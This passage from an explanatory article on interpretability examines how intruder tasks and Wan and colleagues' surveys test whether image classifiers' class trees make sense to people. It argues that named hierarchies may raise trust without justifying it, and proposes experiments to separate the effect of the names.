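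High agreement on a name shows that it isn't one person's invention, but people who speak the same language may all make the same mistake. Nearly everyone shown cats, dogs and horses will write "animals", even if the network grouped them by fur. Asking people to name random groups of the same sizes would show how often they agree when the groups don't come from the network.

### Finding the intruder

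The intruder task uses no names for the groups. Jonathan Chang and colleagues devised it in 2009 for topic models, which are programs that sort the words in a collection of documents into topics. They showed people five words that belonged strongly to one topic and one that didn't, and asked which word was out of place. If the topic makes sense to people, the intruder is easy to find. Models that predicted new text better did not always have topics that made more sense, so measuring a model's accuracy could not replace asking people.

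For a class tree, the researcher could show readers five classes from one branch and one from elsewhere, and ask them to pick the intruder. A reader who guesses will be right one time in six, and if ten readers guess independently, there is about a 1.5 per cent chance that five or more will be right. What the test shows depends heavily on the intruder. A fire truck among five breeds of dog is easy to spot, so finding it shows only that the branch isn't a random mixture. A wolf among the same breeds would test whether the branch has a boundary that people recognise.

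Running the task once with pictures and once with written class names could help distinguish similar appearance from similar meaning. A group containing "flatfish" and "man" might seem coherent in photographs of anglers, but not as a list of words. If readers can find the intruder only in the pictures, the group is probably based on appearance or setting. Finding it from the names would be better evidence that the group matches a human category, although readers may imagine what the named things look like.

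In 2019 Amirata Ghorbani and colleagues used similar tasks on a vision network, grouping image patches that the classifier represented alike, such as parts of wheels. People found the patch that didn't belong nearly every time, and often chose the same word for a group. Because the groups contained pieces of pictures rather than whole classes, this shows that people can recognise visual features in a network, but not that they would recognise the branches of its class tree.

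### When a tree persuades people

Wan and colleagues ran three surveys to test how people respond to class trees, using networks trained on CIFAR-10. They compared their tree-trained network with an ordinary one whose answers came with saliency maps, which highlight the parts of a picture that most affected the answer.

In one survey, people had to say which of three pictures a network had got wrong, without seeing its final answer. With saliency maps and class probabilities, they identified the mistake in 87 of 600 responses. With the tree's decisions, such as "Animal (90%)" followed by "Mammal (95%)", they did so in 237. Guessing at random would give about 200 correct responses, so people did only slightly better than chance with the tree and much worse with saliency maps. Wan and colleagues describe the tree's result as nearly three times better, but that compares it with saliency maps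 rather than with guessing. Part of the difficulty was unavoidable, since about 37 per cent of the tree's errors happen at the last fork, which the survey left out.

Another survey used pictures so blurred that people recognised only 27.2 per cent of them unaided. People then saw two suggested answers, always different, one from the ordinary network with a saliency map and the other from the tree with its sequence of decisions ("Animal, Mammal, Cat").

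| | How often it was right | Share of responses that agreed with it |
|---|---|---|
| Tree | 30% | 52% |
| Ordinary network | 30% | 28% |
| Neither | – | 20% |

Wan and colleagues count the preference for the tree as an improvement in trust. The two networks were right equally often, so the extra trust was not a response to better answers overall. But people could evidently still make out something in the blurred pictures, so their trust wasn't entirely blind. They got 42.5 per cent of the pictures right, more than they would have by always following either network. Even if a third of the responses that rejected both answers were correct, those that sided with one of the networks must have been right about 45 per cent of the time.

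The last survey showed people pictures on which both networks gave the same answer and asked which of the two "experts" they trusted more. Among the 374 who chose one, 65.9 per cent preferred the tree. When the shared answer was wrong, the figure was 73.5 per cent. A useful explanation should make people more suspicious of a wrong answer, but the tree's advantage was, if anything, larger when the answer was wrong.

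Some of this trust may come from the familiar names, because "Animal, Mammal, Cat" reads like a chain of reasoning. But readers already know that a cat is a mammal and an animal. Wan and colleagues took the names from WordNet, so these labels would be true of a cat whatever the network had responded to at each fork. Without the probabilities, readers learn very little from the sequence beyond the final answer.

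Research on other kinds of chart suggests that people are warier of those that contradict their beliefs. In *Contextualization or Rationalization?* (2026), a participant who saw a chart linking exercise to higher cholesterol rated their trust in it at under 10 per cent. Only three of the people interviewed in person reacted to a chart this way. If readers of class trees behave similarly, they will question a branch named "whole" that contains a bird and a plane, but not one named "animal".

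The surveys don't show whether the names made people trust the tree more, because none of them varied the names. Unlike the saliency maps, the tree also used words and showed several steps, and its wrong answers may have looked more plausible in the blurred pictures. Researchers could separate these explanations by keeping the pictures and answers fixed and showing different groups of people the answer alone, the usual sequence of names, or the same sequence with a number in place of each name. If people trusted the numbered sequence less than the named one, the names were responsible for the difference. If they trusted the answer alone as much as the answer with the named sequence, the tree had not increased their trust.
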